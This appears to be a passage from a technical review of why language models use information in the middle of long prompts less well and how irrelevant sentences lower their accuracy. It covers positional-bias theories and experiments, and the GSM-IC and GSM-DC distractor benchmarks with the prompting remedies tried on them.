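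Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*. They hid a short text in a long prompt and asked six open models two true-or-false questions about it. One question was about a stated fact, such as whether Julie is younger than Julian. The other required combining this fact with a second one, for example to tell whether Samantha is younger than Julian. When a model got the first question wrong, it got the second right only 35% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. When it got the first right, it got the second right 72% to 82% of the time, and the position of the text mattered much less.

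This suggests that the main difficulty is finding the information rather than using it. A thinking model may do better because it can copy the relevant sentence into its reasoning, which puts the sentence near the end of the text when the model answers.

Thinking does not protect against every change of position. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, moved the question itself. They placed a school arithmetic problem at the end or in the middle of a prompt and filled the rest with worked problems, unanswered problems or ordinary prose. With 64,000 tokens of worked problems, moving the question to the middle changed the accuracy of three 2026 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, by at most 4 points. Unanswered problems did far more harm, even in prompts of 8,000 tokens:

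| Model | Thinking | Question at the end | Question in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | on | 100 | 68 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | on | 98 | 78 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | on | 100 | 44 |
| GLM-5.1 | off | 100 | 64 |

Each percentage comes from only 50 questions and could be off by as much as 14 points, but most of these drops are too large to be noise. The models may be partly confused about which problem to answer, since the filler also consists of problems. In an earlier group of five models, 76% of the wrong answers given when the question was in the middle matched the answer to a filler problem. Repeating the question at the end of the 8,000-token prompts brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal accuracy, so a retrieval system that puts the question last should avoid this failure.

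### Prompts that nearly fill the window

The 20-passage prompts take up a tiny part of a modern context window, but Google tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on prompts that nearly filled its window. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, McKinnon (2025) inserted 20 invented snippets of dialogue at even intervals throughout the transcript of the television series *Friends*, including one in which Joey mentions having signed up for banjo lessons. The prompt ended with 26 questions about the snippets, which the model had to answer all at once with thinking off. It answered all 26 correctly at each of seven prompt lengths, from 13% to 92% of its limit of 1,048,576 tokens.

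A perfect score leaves no position gap, but 26 questions are too few to rule out a small one. If the model's true accuracy were 89%, it would still get all 26 right about one time in 20. Only six or seven of the 20 snippets were in the middle third of the transcript. The test was easy because each question had one matching snippet and, as McKinnon points out, no competing or conflicting facts. The result shows that the model can find information anywhere in a very long prompt, but not how well it picks the right passage from several plausible ones. On a harder search through transcripts, *TimeStampEval* (2025) found that the same model's exact-match accuracy was above 95% up to 400,000 tokens but fell to 84% at 900,000.

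*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, filled prompts of up to about 130,000 tokens with hard distractors, which were passages that a retriever had ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. It placed the answer passage at six evenly spaced positions. Many models of that time did best when the answer passage was near the end.

Veseli and colleagues suggest that the shape of the curve depends on how full the window is. Their six models had windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. For each model, they padded the relevant text with filler until the prompt took up between 6% and 100% of the window, and placed the text at the start, in the middle or at the end. They measured the weakness in the middle as

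$$(a_{\text{first}} - a_{\text{middle}}) + (a_{\text{last}} - a_{\text{middle}})$$

where each $a$ is the accuracy at that position. They set the measure to zero unless both differences were positive.

On average across the models, accuracy was lowest in the middle for prompts that filled up to about half of the window. In fuller prompts, accuracy at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy at the end held up. This made the measure drop sharply, although the middle had not necessarily improved. For example, accuracies of 90% at the start, 80% in the middle and 88% at the end give a value of 18. If accuracy at the start falls to 78%, the model has become worse, but the value drops to zero because accuracy now rises towards the end of the prompt instead of forming a U.

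The 2023 experiment gives reason to doubt that the advertised window itself causes this change. Prompts with 20 passages filled almost three quarters of the standard GPT-3.5-Turbo's window but less than a fifth of the extended version's, yet both versions had nearly the same accuracy curve, with a large advantage for the start. The length of the texts a model was trained on may matter more than its advertised limit. Veseli and colleagues themselves suggest that models may favor the start and end of shorter prompts because they saw mostly short texts in training.

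Two later results fit this explanation. Ma and colleagues sorted their 20-passage prompts for the original Vicuna-7B into thirds by length. The shortest third averaged 3,175 tokens and the longest 3,595, close to the model's limit of about 4,000. In the shortest third, the model scored 5 to 7 points higher with the answer passage first than with it last. This lead shrank by 15 to 24 points per 1,000 tokens, depending on the instruction, which is roughly enough to erase it in the longest third.

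*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, through additional training on long texts. In prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model was especially weak on facts placed 30% to 80% of the way through, but this weakness became much smaller as training continued. Two models with the same context window can therefore differ quite a lot in how well they use facts at different positions.

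The results are compatible given these differences. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find facts that had no competing answers in the prompt, and most of Li and colleagues' models had to find an English passage among unrelated ones. These tasks are easy enough that a capable model does about equally well at every position. Qwen2.5-7B faced hard distractors in prompts that were short relative to its context window, and its accuracy dipped at the middle positions. The longest HELMET prompts filled the entire context window of many 2024 models. At that length, Veseli and colleagues would expect the start of the prompt to lose its advantage and the end to keep it.

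### The newest models

No position-controlled test was found for the current flagship models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Developers' own announcements may not provide one either. Zhang and colleagues checked the main result tables for four flagship models of 2026: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. None of the tables included any of seven common families of long-prompt benchmarks, though all of them included results for coding and for tasks carried out in a browser or terminal.

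The nearest available figures are for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model. Willison reports that it scored 100% on prompts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on prompts of 512,000 to a million tokens in OpenAI's eight-needle benchmark, which tests finding information in long prompts. Accuracy on that task therefore did not vary with position in the shorter range, but it could still have varied in the longer one. If all the errors there came from the one-third of cases with the information in the middle, accuracy on those cases would be about 89%.

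## Why the middle is used less

Researchers attribute the U-shaped curve either to the design of the Transformer, especially its causal mask, or to the training texts and tasks. In 2023, Liu and colleagues ran several comparisons relevant to both explanations. Later researchers have proposed mathematical theories, taken measurements on untrained networks, and trained models from scratch on simple recall tasks.

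### Changing the model and the prompt

The open models in the main 2023 experiment processed their prompts with a causal mask. For comparison, Liu and colleagues tested two encoder-decoder models, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2. This type of model processes the prompt with one network, the encoder, and generates the answer with another, the decoder. The encoder has no causal mask, so each token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones.

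Flan-UL2 was trained on prompts of up to 2,048 tokens. With ten passages, which fit within that length, its accuracy differed by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions for the answer. With 20 or 30 passages, which did not fit, accuracy was lower when the answer was in the middle. Flan-T5-XXL, trained on texts of only 512 tokens, followed a similar pattern. Reading in both directions may therefore reduce the effect of position, but only at lengths seen in training. The results for longer prompts also mean that a model can use the middle of its prompt less well even without a causal mask there.

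An encoder can process each passage in light of the question, even if the question comes last. To give the left-to-right models the same advantage, Liu and colleagues put the question before the passages as well as after them. In the test with random strings, where the models only had to find a match, this made every model nearly perfect at every length. In question answering, where the models had to choose among plausible passages, it hardly changed how accuracy varied with the position of the answer. Accuracy rose slightly when the answer passage came first and fell slightly when it came elsewhere.

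Another possible cause was instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of instructions and good responses. The instruction usually comes first in these examples, which could teach a model to favor the start of its prompt. But MPT-30B already had a U-shaped curve before tuning, with a position gap of nearly 10 points. After tuning, the gap was about 4 points, so tuning seems to have reduced the problem.

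Liu and colleagues also compared three sizes of Llama-2, an open model from Meta. The 7-billion-parameter version favored only the end of the prompt, while the versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters favored both ends. Tuning cut the 13-billion version's gap from 20 points to 10 but made little difference to the largest version. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found no advantage for the start because their models, with under a billion parameters, were too small.

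Model size may not be the whole reason. Hutter and colleagues later used shorter prompts and found that Llama-2 7B did worse when the answer passage came at the end. The 2023 prompts nearly filled Llama-2's 4,096-token window, and Veseli and colleagues found that the start loses its advantage when prompts are that full. But the larger versions of Llama-2 kept that advantage on the 2023 prompts.

### How a bias builds up over layers

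A small example shows how the causal mask can favor early tokens. If a prompt has four tokens and all attention scores are equal, each token takes equal shares from itself and every earlier token. After one layer, the last token's list of numbers is made up of a quarter from each of the four tokens, so there is no preference for early tokens yet.

In the second layer, the last token again averages four lists, but these are already mixtures. Token 1's list still contains only token 1, because the mask hides everything after it. Token 2's list is half token 1, token 3's is a third, and token 4's is a quarter. The share of token 1 in the new average is therefore

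$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{4}\right)=52\%$$

Token 4's original content appeared only in its own list, where it made up a quarter, so its share falls to a sixteenth, or about 6%. A third layer raises token 1's share to 72% and lowers token 4's to under 2%.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this continues as layers are added, with the first token's share approaching 100%. Their proof allows unequal scores, provided the network's weights stay within fixed bounds. It works because the softmax never sets a permitted attention weight to exactly zero, so some of the first token's content reaches every later token in every layer. The proof covers only the attention part of the Transformer.

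One omitted part is the residual connection. A Transformer layer adds the result of attention to a token's list instead of replacing the list, so some of the token's own content passes through unchanged. In the example, suppose each new list is half old content and half attention average.

Position encoding can also favor late tokens. ALiBi, the method used in MPT, lowers each attention score by a fixed amount per token of distance. With a penalty of 0.69 per token, each step back halves the attention weight. The table shows the percentage each token contributes to the last token's list.

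| Components | Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask only | 1 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Mask only | 2 | 52.1 | 27.1 | 14.6 | 6.3 |
| Mask only | 3 | 72.0 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Mask and residual connection | 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| Mask and residual connection | 2 | 25.5 | 19.3 | 16.1 | 39.1 |
| Mask and residual connection | 3 | 37.9 | 22.0 | 15.6 | 24.4 |
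| Mask and distance penalty | 1 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 53.3 |
| Mask and distance penalty | 2 | 18.5 | 23.6 | 29.5 | 28.4 |
| Mask and distance penalty | 3 | 32.5 | 28.0 | 24.4 | 15.2 |

With residual connections, two or three layers produce a U. It does not last if the mix stays the same: after 24 layers, token 1 would contribute 99.7%. The distance penalty strongly favors late tokens in a single layer, but the effect of the mask outweighs it by the third. Wu and colleagues derived the general pattern for long prompts. The most influential token is about

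$$\frac{t}{e^{m}-1}$$

tokens from the end, where $m$ is the penalty per token and $t$ the number of layers after the first. More layers move the peak toward the start, and a larger penalty moves it toward the end. They found a similar but weaker pull toward late tokens for rotary encoding, assuming that the model relies on the pairs of numbers that rotate most slowly.

### Comparing the theories with real networks

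The equal scores in the example are close to what happens in a network before training, when its weights are random and no query matches any key particularly well. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the consequences for long prompts. The calculation leaves out normalization and the feed-forward parts of each layer, which process tokens one at a time, and uses the same residual mix in every layer. Without residual connections, a token a fraction $x$ of the way through the prompt has an influence on the last token of

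$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

where $H$ is the number of layers. With one layer, the influence is 1 everywhere. With two, it is 2.3 a tenth of the way in, 0.69 halfway and 0.11 nine tenths of the way in. Residual connections add a separate spike on the final token.

To test this, Chowdhury measured how much a tiny change to each input token would change the output at the last position. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B, the profile over 2,048 tokens had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the formulas. Removing rotary encoding barely changed the profile, because random queries and keys have no preferred direction, so rotating them does not make any distance more likely to score highly. Untrained GPT-2 models with 12 and 24 layers, which use a different position encoding, also had U-shaped profiles. A strong bias toward the start can therefore arise without training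 or rotary encoding.

The result explains much less about the end of the prompt. The spike is only on the final token, which in a typical retrieval prompt comes after the question and is not part of any passage. Influence keeps falling up to that token, so the last passage should have the least influence. In the table above, token 3 has the smallest share in the two- and three-layer rows with residual connections. But GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 9 points higher when the answer passage was last than when it was tenth. Chowdhury found that in a trained Qwen2-0.5B the spike had spread over the last 10% to 15% of the tokens, so the wider advantage for late text appeared only with training.

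Chowdhury also describes the middle as a "dead zone" that deepens with $(H-1)!$, the factorial in the formula above. For 24 layers, this is about 26 sextillion, but the measured influence at the peak was only about 100 times that at the lowest point. The influence of the middle doesn't fall as far because its content can pass unchanged through some layers and mix with other content in the rest.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, point out that Chowdhury's formula gives a declining curve and an isolated spike rather than a broad U. They let the residual mix differ between layers and measure it in trained models. The share $\lambda$ that comes from attention is

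$$\lambda=\frac{\lVert X_{\text{new}}\rVert+\lVert \text{attention}\rVert-\lVert X_{\text{old}}\rVert}{2\,\lVert X_{\text{new}}\rVert}$$

where the double bars denote the overall size of a set of numbers. If the old lists have size 10 and attention adds 2 in the same direction, the new size is 12 and $\lambda$ is one sixth.

Their theory also leaves out normalization and feed-forward layers. It assumes that a later token never gives a larger share of its attention to the same opening stretch of the prompt than an earlier token does, which was very nearly true in the models they checked. Under this assumption, they proved that the mask shifts influence toward the start with each added layer, while stronger residual connections and distance penalties shift it toward the end. They also proved that in an infinitely deep network, the first token takes over completely if the values of $\lambda$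 sum to infinity, as they must with any constant mix, but not if the sum is finite.

They compared predicted and measured influence for ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, on up to three collections of text. They measured error as the average distance influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the prompt's length. The mean error was 0.62 for the attention-only theory, 0.60 for a fixed half-and-half mix, and 0.09 for the measured mix. For the models with ALiBi, the prediction used only the mask, the distance penalties and the measured mix, not the content of the text. The theory also correctly predicted the direction of change in all 24 comparisons in which they strengthened or weakened the output of attention.

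This is good evidence that the three components shape influence in trained models. It does not separate the effect of the architecture from that of training, because training determines the mix of components. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and correct answers to future work. They cite a layer-by-layer study by Rahimi and colleagues in which the bias persisted in scrambled text, which suggests that the bias does not depend on meaning.

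Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi (2026), in *Kinetic Theory for Transformers and the Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomenon*, calculate a form of retrieval accuracy, but for a much simpler model. Each token is a point on a circle that moves under the influence of earlier tokens. Tokens further back in the sequence have less influence, as in ALiBi. The tokens start at independent random points, and there are no trained weights. The answer is the vocabulary item closest to where the last token ends up. If the process runs for a short enough time, accuracy as a function of the source token's position in the sequence is U-shaped, with a single minimum between the ends.

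In this model, the advantage for late tokens comes from the distance penalty and extends beyond the final token to a stretch of text. The proof requires that penalty and does not cover rotary encoding, which most open models now use. The size of the predicted effect also fits poorly with observed results. Predicted accuracy equals the score for random guessing plus a correction inversely proportional to the number of tokens. Language models that answer most questions correctly score far above random guessing, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy gap between positions grew when Liu and colleagues added passages.

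### What training adds

Wu and colleagues also trained small attention networks to look up the label of an item among eight labeled examples. When the correct example was equally likely to be in any position, the networks favored early positions, more strongly with more layers, and no U-shaped pattern appeared. When the correct example was always first or last in training, networks with position encoding did worst in the middle. With a causal mask but no position encoding, the network learned to favor the first position but not the last. In these experiments, the architecture alone favored the start, and the U depended on training data that favored both ends.

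In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) attribute the weaker use of the middle to information retrieval demands. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 from random weights, using lists of 64 nouns. In one task, free recall, the models had to repeat the whole list in any order. In the other, running span, they had to repeat only the last one to seven items.

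In free recall, the models were nearly perfectly accurate at every position, but they tended to begin with the first items. In running span, they did better on the latest items. When the models had to do both, GPT-2's accuracy on the full list became U-shaped. Llama-3.2 still recalled almost everything, but it now started from either end of the list. In a related task, filling gaps in a sequence of symbols, Llama-3.2's accuracy was also U-shaped, but the curve was much shallower than GPT-2's.

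The advantage for late items is unsurprising because the combined task requires them twice. The advantage for early items is more interesting, because free recall requires every item equally. To test whether architecture was responsible, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads items in order, also began with the first items. T5, an encoder-decoder model, was about equally likely to begin anywhere. Even the smaller GPT-2 favored early items, so a model doesn't need billions of parameters to develop this preference if its training task encourages it.

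The researchers connect the early advantage to attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the very first, that receive a large share of attention but carry little meaning. They identified layers in which the first token received over 80% of the attention on average, and disrupted that attention. Free recall became worse, especially for the first item, and GPT-2's U-shaped curve disappeared in the combined task. Performance on the running span task hardly changed. Disrupting attention to other positions impaired recall only around those positions, which makes it less likely that the size of the disruption alone explains the results.

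These experiments show that a mixture of demands can produce the curve, but they don't show that it does so in commercial models. A list of 64 nouns is very different from a prompt with 20 passages, and Salvatore and colleagues did not measure how often ordinary training text requires each kind of recall. But unlike an explanation based only on the mask, their account allows models with similar designs to have different curves.

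### Models that read in both directions

Diffusion language models offer another test of the causal mask's role. They start with blanks in place of the response and fill them in over several steps, and each token can attend to tokens before and after it. If the mask causes the bias toward early tokens, these models should not have it.

*Prefilling-dLLM* and *LongLLaDA* report results that fit this prediction. *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion model with a training length of 2,000 tokens, by placing the answer at ten different positions in the prompt. The model answered perfectly at every position in prompts of up to 4,000 tokens. In prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, accuracy was higher when the information was closer to the response, and it did not rise again at the start of the prompt. Attention weights also declined with distance from the response. The test used only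 30 samples per position, and the perfect scores at shorter lengths suggest that it was easy.

*LongLLaDA* (2025) found the same loss of distant information in another diffusion model, LLaDA, and attributed it to the range of distances seen in training. LLaDA was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, so it learned to handle tokens up to 4,095 positions away in either direction. In longer prompts, it could retrieve information only from within a limited distance.

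Removing the causal mask does not always remove the advantage of early passages. Flan-UL2's encoder also reads in both directions, but beyond its training length the model did better with the answer passage at the start than in the middle. For both the encoder-decoder and diffusion models, position mattered little within the training length and much more beyond it.

### From influence to correct answers

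Being influenced more by some positions in a text than others does not necessarily cause a model to give wrong answers. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured a U-shaped profile of influence in the base version of Qwen3-8B, using ordinary texts of 256 tokens. But in the 20-passage test by Li and colleagues, where the model had to find an answer among unrelated passages, Qwen3-8B's English position gap was only 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. The two measurements used different prompts, and probably different versions of the model.

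Position should matter most when the content does not clearly favor one passage, because the softmax makes attention weights grow exponentially with scores. Suppose that position alone gives a token in the middle a hundredth of the attention weight of one at the start. If the middle token's content gives it a score advantage of 4.6, the two weights are equal, and an advantage of 7 makes its weight 11 times as large. But if the early token belongs to a hard distractor that matches the question almost as well, the advantage might be only 1, and the middle token then gets less than 3% of the early token's weight. A real model combines many such steps, but the same principle should apply.

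This fits Hutter and colleagues' finding that position had a significant effect among hard distractors but not among random ones. It also fits McKinnon's perfect scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash, since nothing else in that prompt was a plausible alternative to the facts. The lookup of random strings fits less well, because position mattered there even without plausible alternatives. The models may have been poor at matching the key, since giving it to them in advance solved the problem.

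A model's errors sometimes match its pattern of attention. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2023 test with a version of Vicuna-7B that has a 16,000-token window. The model's attention weights, averaged over all layers, were higher for passages at the start and end of the input than for those in the middle, and its responses were strongly biased toward the first passage.

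Chowdhury argues that standard training does not overcome the initial bias. In Qwen2-0.5B, the ratio of the highest to the lowest influence was about 100 before training and 1,000 after. This is a small model, though, and a high ratio is not necessarily a failure, because recent words are more useful for predicting the next one in ordinary text. For a larger model, Hunyuan-A13B, *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* reports that more training on long texts made retrieval from the middle much less weak.

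Training can therefore strengthen or offset the initial bias. The bias is still a reason to expect a model to have trouble using the middle of a prompt when it has had little practice with prompts of that length or cannot easily tell the right passage from its neighbors. But it is not enough to predict the size of the position gap. Instruction tuning, for example, more than halved MPT-30B's gap without changing its architecture.

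## Adding one irrelevant sentence: the experiment of Shi et al.

The 20-passage test could not show whether distractors misled the models or only lengthened the prompt. Shi and colleagues came closer to separating these effects by adding one sentence, irrelevant to the answer, to school arithmetic problems. One sentence hardly lengthens a prompt, so if a model then fails, length is unlikely to be the reason.

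### Building the problems

The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with worked solutions. Shi and colleagues took a random 1,000 of them and chose 100 that could be solved with at least one of their prompting methods. Sixty of these need two steps of reasoning, and the rest need up to seven.

Each problem has eight sentence templates, four on its topic and four off it. Most have blanks for a name and a number. In one problem, Jeanne is buying tickets for fairground rides. An on-topic template has somebody riding a number of kilometers to the bus station every day, and an off-topic one gives somebody's shoe size. The name can include one from the problem ("Jeanne's neighbor") or be new (Ada, Tom). The number can be within a factor of ten of the numbers in the problem or far outside that range.

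Eight templates, ten names and eight numbers would give 640 versions of each problem, or 64,000 in all. The finished collection, GSM-IC, has 58,052. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the added sentences were grammatical and did not change the answers, and they reworded the question where a new sentence made a pronoun ambiguous. To limit costs, they tested a random sample of 4,000 versions, about 40 per problem. The added sentence always came immediately before the question.

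They used two OpenAI models, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and four ways of prompting:

- Chain-of-thought prompting shows the model one solved example with the steps written out.
- Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting gives no example, only the words "Let's think step by step".
- Least-to-most prompting shows an example that splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order.
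- Program prompting shows a solution in the form of a short Python program. The model writes a similar one, and a computer runs it.

### Jessica, Claire and Lucy

In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. All three methods that use an example got this right. When Shi and colleagues added that twenty years ago "the age of Claire's father is 3 times of Jessica's age", all three went wrong in different ways.

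With chain-of-thought prompting, the model subtracted 6 from 20 and answered 14. With program prompting, it worked out Claire's age correctly but subtracted the six years instead of adding them, which gives 12. The program also calculated the father's age, but this had no effect on the result. With least-to-most prompting, the model again found Claire's age, then worked through a series of equations about the father and concluded that Jessica was 2.

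The error in a second problem is simpler. Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, which leaves $76. When the problem also mentioned that the monthly rent of Lucy's mother is $10, all three methods subtracted the rent and gave $66. Shi and colleagues found that misusing the irrelevant number in this way was common. The program for Jessica's age shows that an irrelevant sentence can also cause an error when its number isn't used to calculate the answer.

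The sentences are not always plausible. Read literally, the one about Claire's father makes him 12 years old two years before Claire was born.

### Three measures of accuracy

Shi and colleagues report three figures. Micro accuracy is the share of all 4,000 versions that the model solves. Macro accuracy is the share of the 100 original problems for which it solves every tested version. Normalized accuracy divides either figure by the accuracy on the original problems. For chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4% on the versions, so normalized micro accuracy is

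$$\frac{72.4}{95.0}=76.2\%$$

The table gives the results for code-davinci-002 in percent.

| Prompting method | Original problems | Micro | Normalized micro | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 76.2 | 6.0 |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 82.4 | 18.0 |
| Program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 65.5 | 5.0 |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 44.0 | 29.0 | 65.9 | 1.0 |

The macro figures look catastrophic, but the measure is very strict. With 40 versions per problem, a model that failed only 2% of the time, independently for each version, would solve all 40 for

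$$0.98^{40}\approx 45\%$$

of the problems. Macro accuracy therefore depends on how many versions the researchers try. With only the off-topic sentences, chain-of-thought prompting scored 33.0%, and with only the on-topic ones 10.2%. Both figures are above the overall 6.0%, because fewer versions had to come out right.

If the model had independently failed each version 27.6% of the time, its chance of solving all 40 versions of a problem would have been about one in 400,000, far below the observed 6.0%. The errors must therefore cluster, with the model solving some problems whichever sentence was added and failing often on others.

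The drop from 95.0% probably overstates the harm somewhat. Shi and colleagues picked 100 problems that their methods could solve, so chain-of-thought prompting solved 95.0% of them, compared with 60.3% of a larger GSM8K sample. It may have only narrowly solved some of the 100, and even a harmless change of wording might have made it fail on those. The experiment did not include harmlessly reworded problems for comparison.

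The selection of problems may also affect the comparison between the two models. With chain-of-thought prompting, text-davinci-003 solved 80.0% of the original problems and 68.4% of the versions with an irrelevant sentence added (85.4% normalized), so it kept a larger share of its accuracy than the other model did. If the chosen problems mostly suited the other model, text-davinci-003 would have solved fewer of the originals by luck, and so had fewer of those successes to lose when the sentence was added.

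### Which sentences did the most harm

Every kind of sentence was added to the same 100 problems, so the selection of problems cannot explain why some kinds lowered accuracy more than others. The table shows micro accuracy for code-davinci-002.

| Added sentence | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| On topic | 63.1 | 70.8 | 44.1 |
| Off topic | 80.7 | 83.4 | 63.5 |
| Name overlaps with the problem | 68.3 | 77.0 | 50.7 |
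| New name | 76.6 | 78.2 | 58.4 |
| Number of similar size | 70.2 | 77.2 | 54.3 |
| Number of very different size | 74.6 | 77.8 | 54.5 |

Topic mattered most, with differences of 12.6 to 19.4 points. Overlapping names made a difference of 8 points for two methods and about 1 point for least-to-most prompting. The size of the number mattered least, although a shopper's 5,000 tomatoes should be easier to dismiss as irrelevant than 5. The models apparently did not check whether a quantity made sense in the problem.

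This matches the pattern in retrieval, where hard distractors reduce accuracy more than random ones. But even an off-topic sentence, such as one about a shoe size, lowered the score of chain-of-thought prompting by 14 points compared with the original problems.

Chain-of-thought and program prompting were much less accurate on problems with four or more reasoning steps, while least-to-most prompting did about equally well regardless of the number of steps. One reason may be that its smaller questions specify what the model needs to find before it starts calculating.

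### Prompts that reduced the errors

Shi and colleagues tried three remedies that require no training. The first was an instruction: "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." The second added a distractor to the solved example. The original example has Elsa and Anna counting their apples, and the new version adds that Liz has four peaches, which the solution ignores. The third was a majority vote, in which the model answers each problem 20 times with some randomness and the most frequent answer is used.

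| Remedy | Chain-of-thought, micro | Chain-of-thought, macro | Least-to-most, micro | Least-to-most, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 6.0 | 77.5 | 18.0 |
| Instruction | 77.8 | 15.0 | 80.6 | 25.0 |
| Distractor in the example | 76.8 | 14.0 | 80.7 | 28.0 |
| Both | 78.1 | 17.0 | 82.8 | 28.0 |
| Majority vote over 20 answers | 88.1 | 30.0 | 93.4 | 45.0 |

For chain-of-thought prompting, adding one sentence that told the model it could ignore irrelevant information recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy. An instruction that said only to solve grade-school math problems made no significant difference, so the gain must have come from the permission to ignore information. Combining the instruction with the changed example was barely better than using the instruction alone. Neither the instruction nor the changed example noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems.

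The vote was far more effective but required 20 times as many answers. It works when the wrong answers differ, as the three methods' answers did for Jessica's age, and fails when they coincide, as they did for Lucy's balance. At least one of the 20 answers was correct for 99.7% of the versions, with either chain-of-thought or least-to-most prompting. The models could therefore solve nearly all of the altered problems some of the time, and the irrelevant sentence mostly made them less reliable.

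Going from one solved example to four raised accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems from 60.3% to 66.3%, but lowered it on altered problems with more than two steps. There it fell from 70.8% to 69.4%, or from 76.0% to 70.6% when the prompt also contained the instruction. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to the examples, none of which contains anything irrelevant. A developer who tuned the prompt on ordinary problems would therefore have chosen the four-example version, which is less robust to irrelevant sentences.

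### From arithmetic to a passage of text

School problems usually contain only the numbers needed to solve them, so a model that uses every number is usually right. A retrieved passage nearly always contains more than the question requires. To test models on text more like this, Shi and colleagues used questions about American football from DROP, a reading test whose passages naturally include irrelevant details. One paragraph describes a game between the Seahawks and the 49ers and mentions five distances. Answering the question requires adding just two of them, the shortest touchdown run and the longest touchdown pass.

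The instruction to ignore irrelevant information helped here too, but by less:

| Model and prompting method | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, chain-of-thought | 67.4 | 68.9 |
| code-davinci-002, least-to-most | 73.4 | 74.4 |
| text-davinci-003, chain-of-thought | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| text-davinci-003, least-to-most | 70.2 | 72.8 |

All four changes are in the same direction, but the test had no version of the passages with the irrelevant details removed, so it doesn't show how much those details lowered accuracy. The researchers also supplied one passage for each question, with no retriever and no competing passages. The evidence that a single irrelevant sentence can cause a large loss of accuracy comes only from short arithmetic problems and two models that were current in early 2023.

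### Up to fifteen distractors, and training on them

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, varied the number of distractors and the number of reasoning steps separately. A program generates the problems in their benchmark, GSM-DC, from a network of quantities. For example, one quantity might be the number of supermarkets on a campus, and another might be one more than that. Some quantities form the path to the answer, while the distractors are connected to the network but are not on that path. The program then turns all the quantities into sentences and shuffles them.

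The program has the correct path, so it can check every step of a solution. The main score, step accuracy, counts a solution only if every equation is correct and it includes all the necessary quantities and no others. On problems with five reasoning steps, xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%.

These scores are not comparable with those on GSM-IC, because a model that calculates an unnecessary quantity scores zero even if its final answer is right. Accuracy on the final answer stayed relatively high. The problems also use unusual arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by five, so 4 times 4 equals 1. The decline in scores as distractors increase is better evidence than the low scores themselves.

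Yang and colleagues also report that the error rate grows roughly as a power of the number of distractors, with an exponent for Grok-3-Beta of 0.11 at two reasoning steps and 0.49 at five. The second exponent does not fit their scores. At five steps, the error rate rose from 57% with one distractor to 81% with 15, which implies an exponent of about 0.13. An exponent of 0.49 would push the error rate above 100%. Distractors plausibly do more harm in longer chains of reasoning, which agrees with what Shi and colleagues found for two of their methods, but these exponents are weak evidence for it.

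Yang and colleagues also used the benchmark to train Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on 30,000 problems with different amounts of irrelevant text. The table shows step accuracy on new problems with up to 15 steps.

| Distractors in the training problems | Test with distractors | Test without distractors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 82.0 |
| Few | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 69.4 |
| Many | 78.0 | 82.3 |
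| Mixed | 73.2 | 78.1 |

Training on heavily distracted problems more than doubled accuracy on distracted problems without lowering it on clean ones. Oddly, training with few distractors lowered accuracy on clean problems by almost 15 points. The best training also raised accuracy on problems of 16 to 22 steps, longer than any in the training set, but only from 13.2% to 18.6%. Adding a second model, which scored partial solutions and guided the search for the next step, raised accuracy on these longer problems by another 5.6 points.

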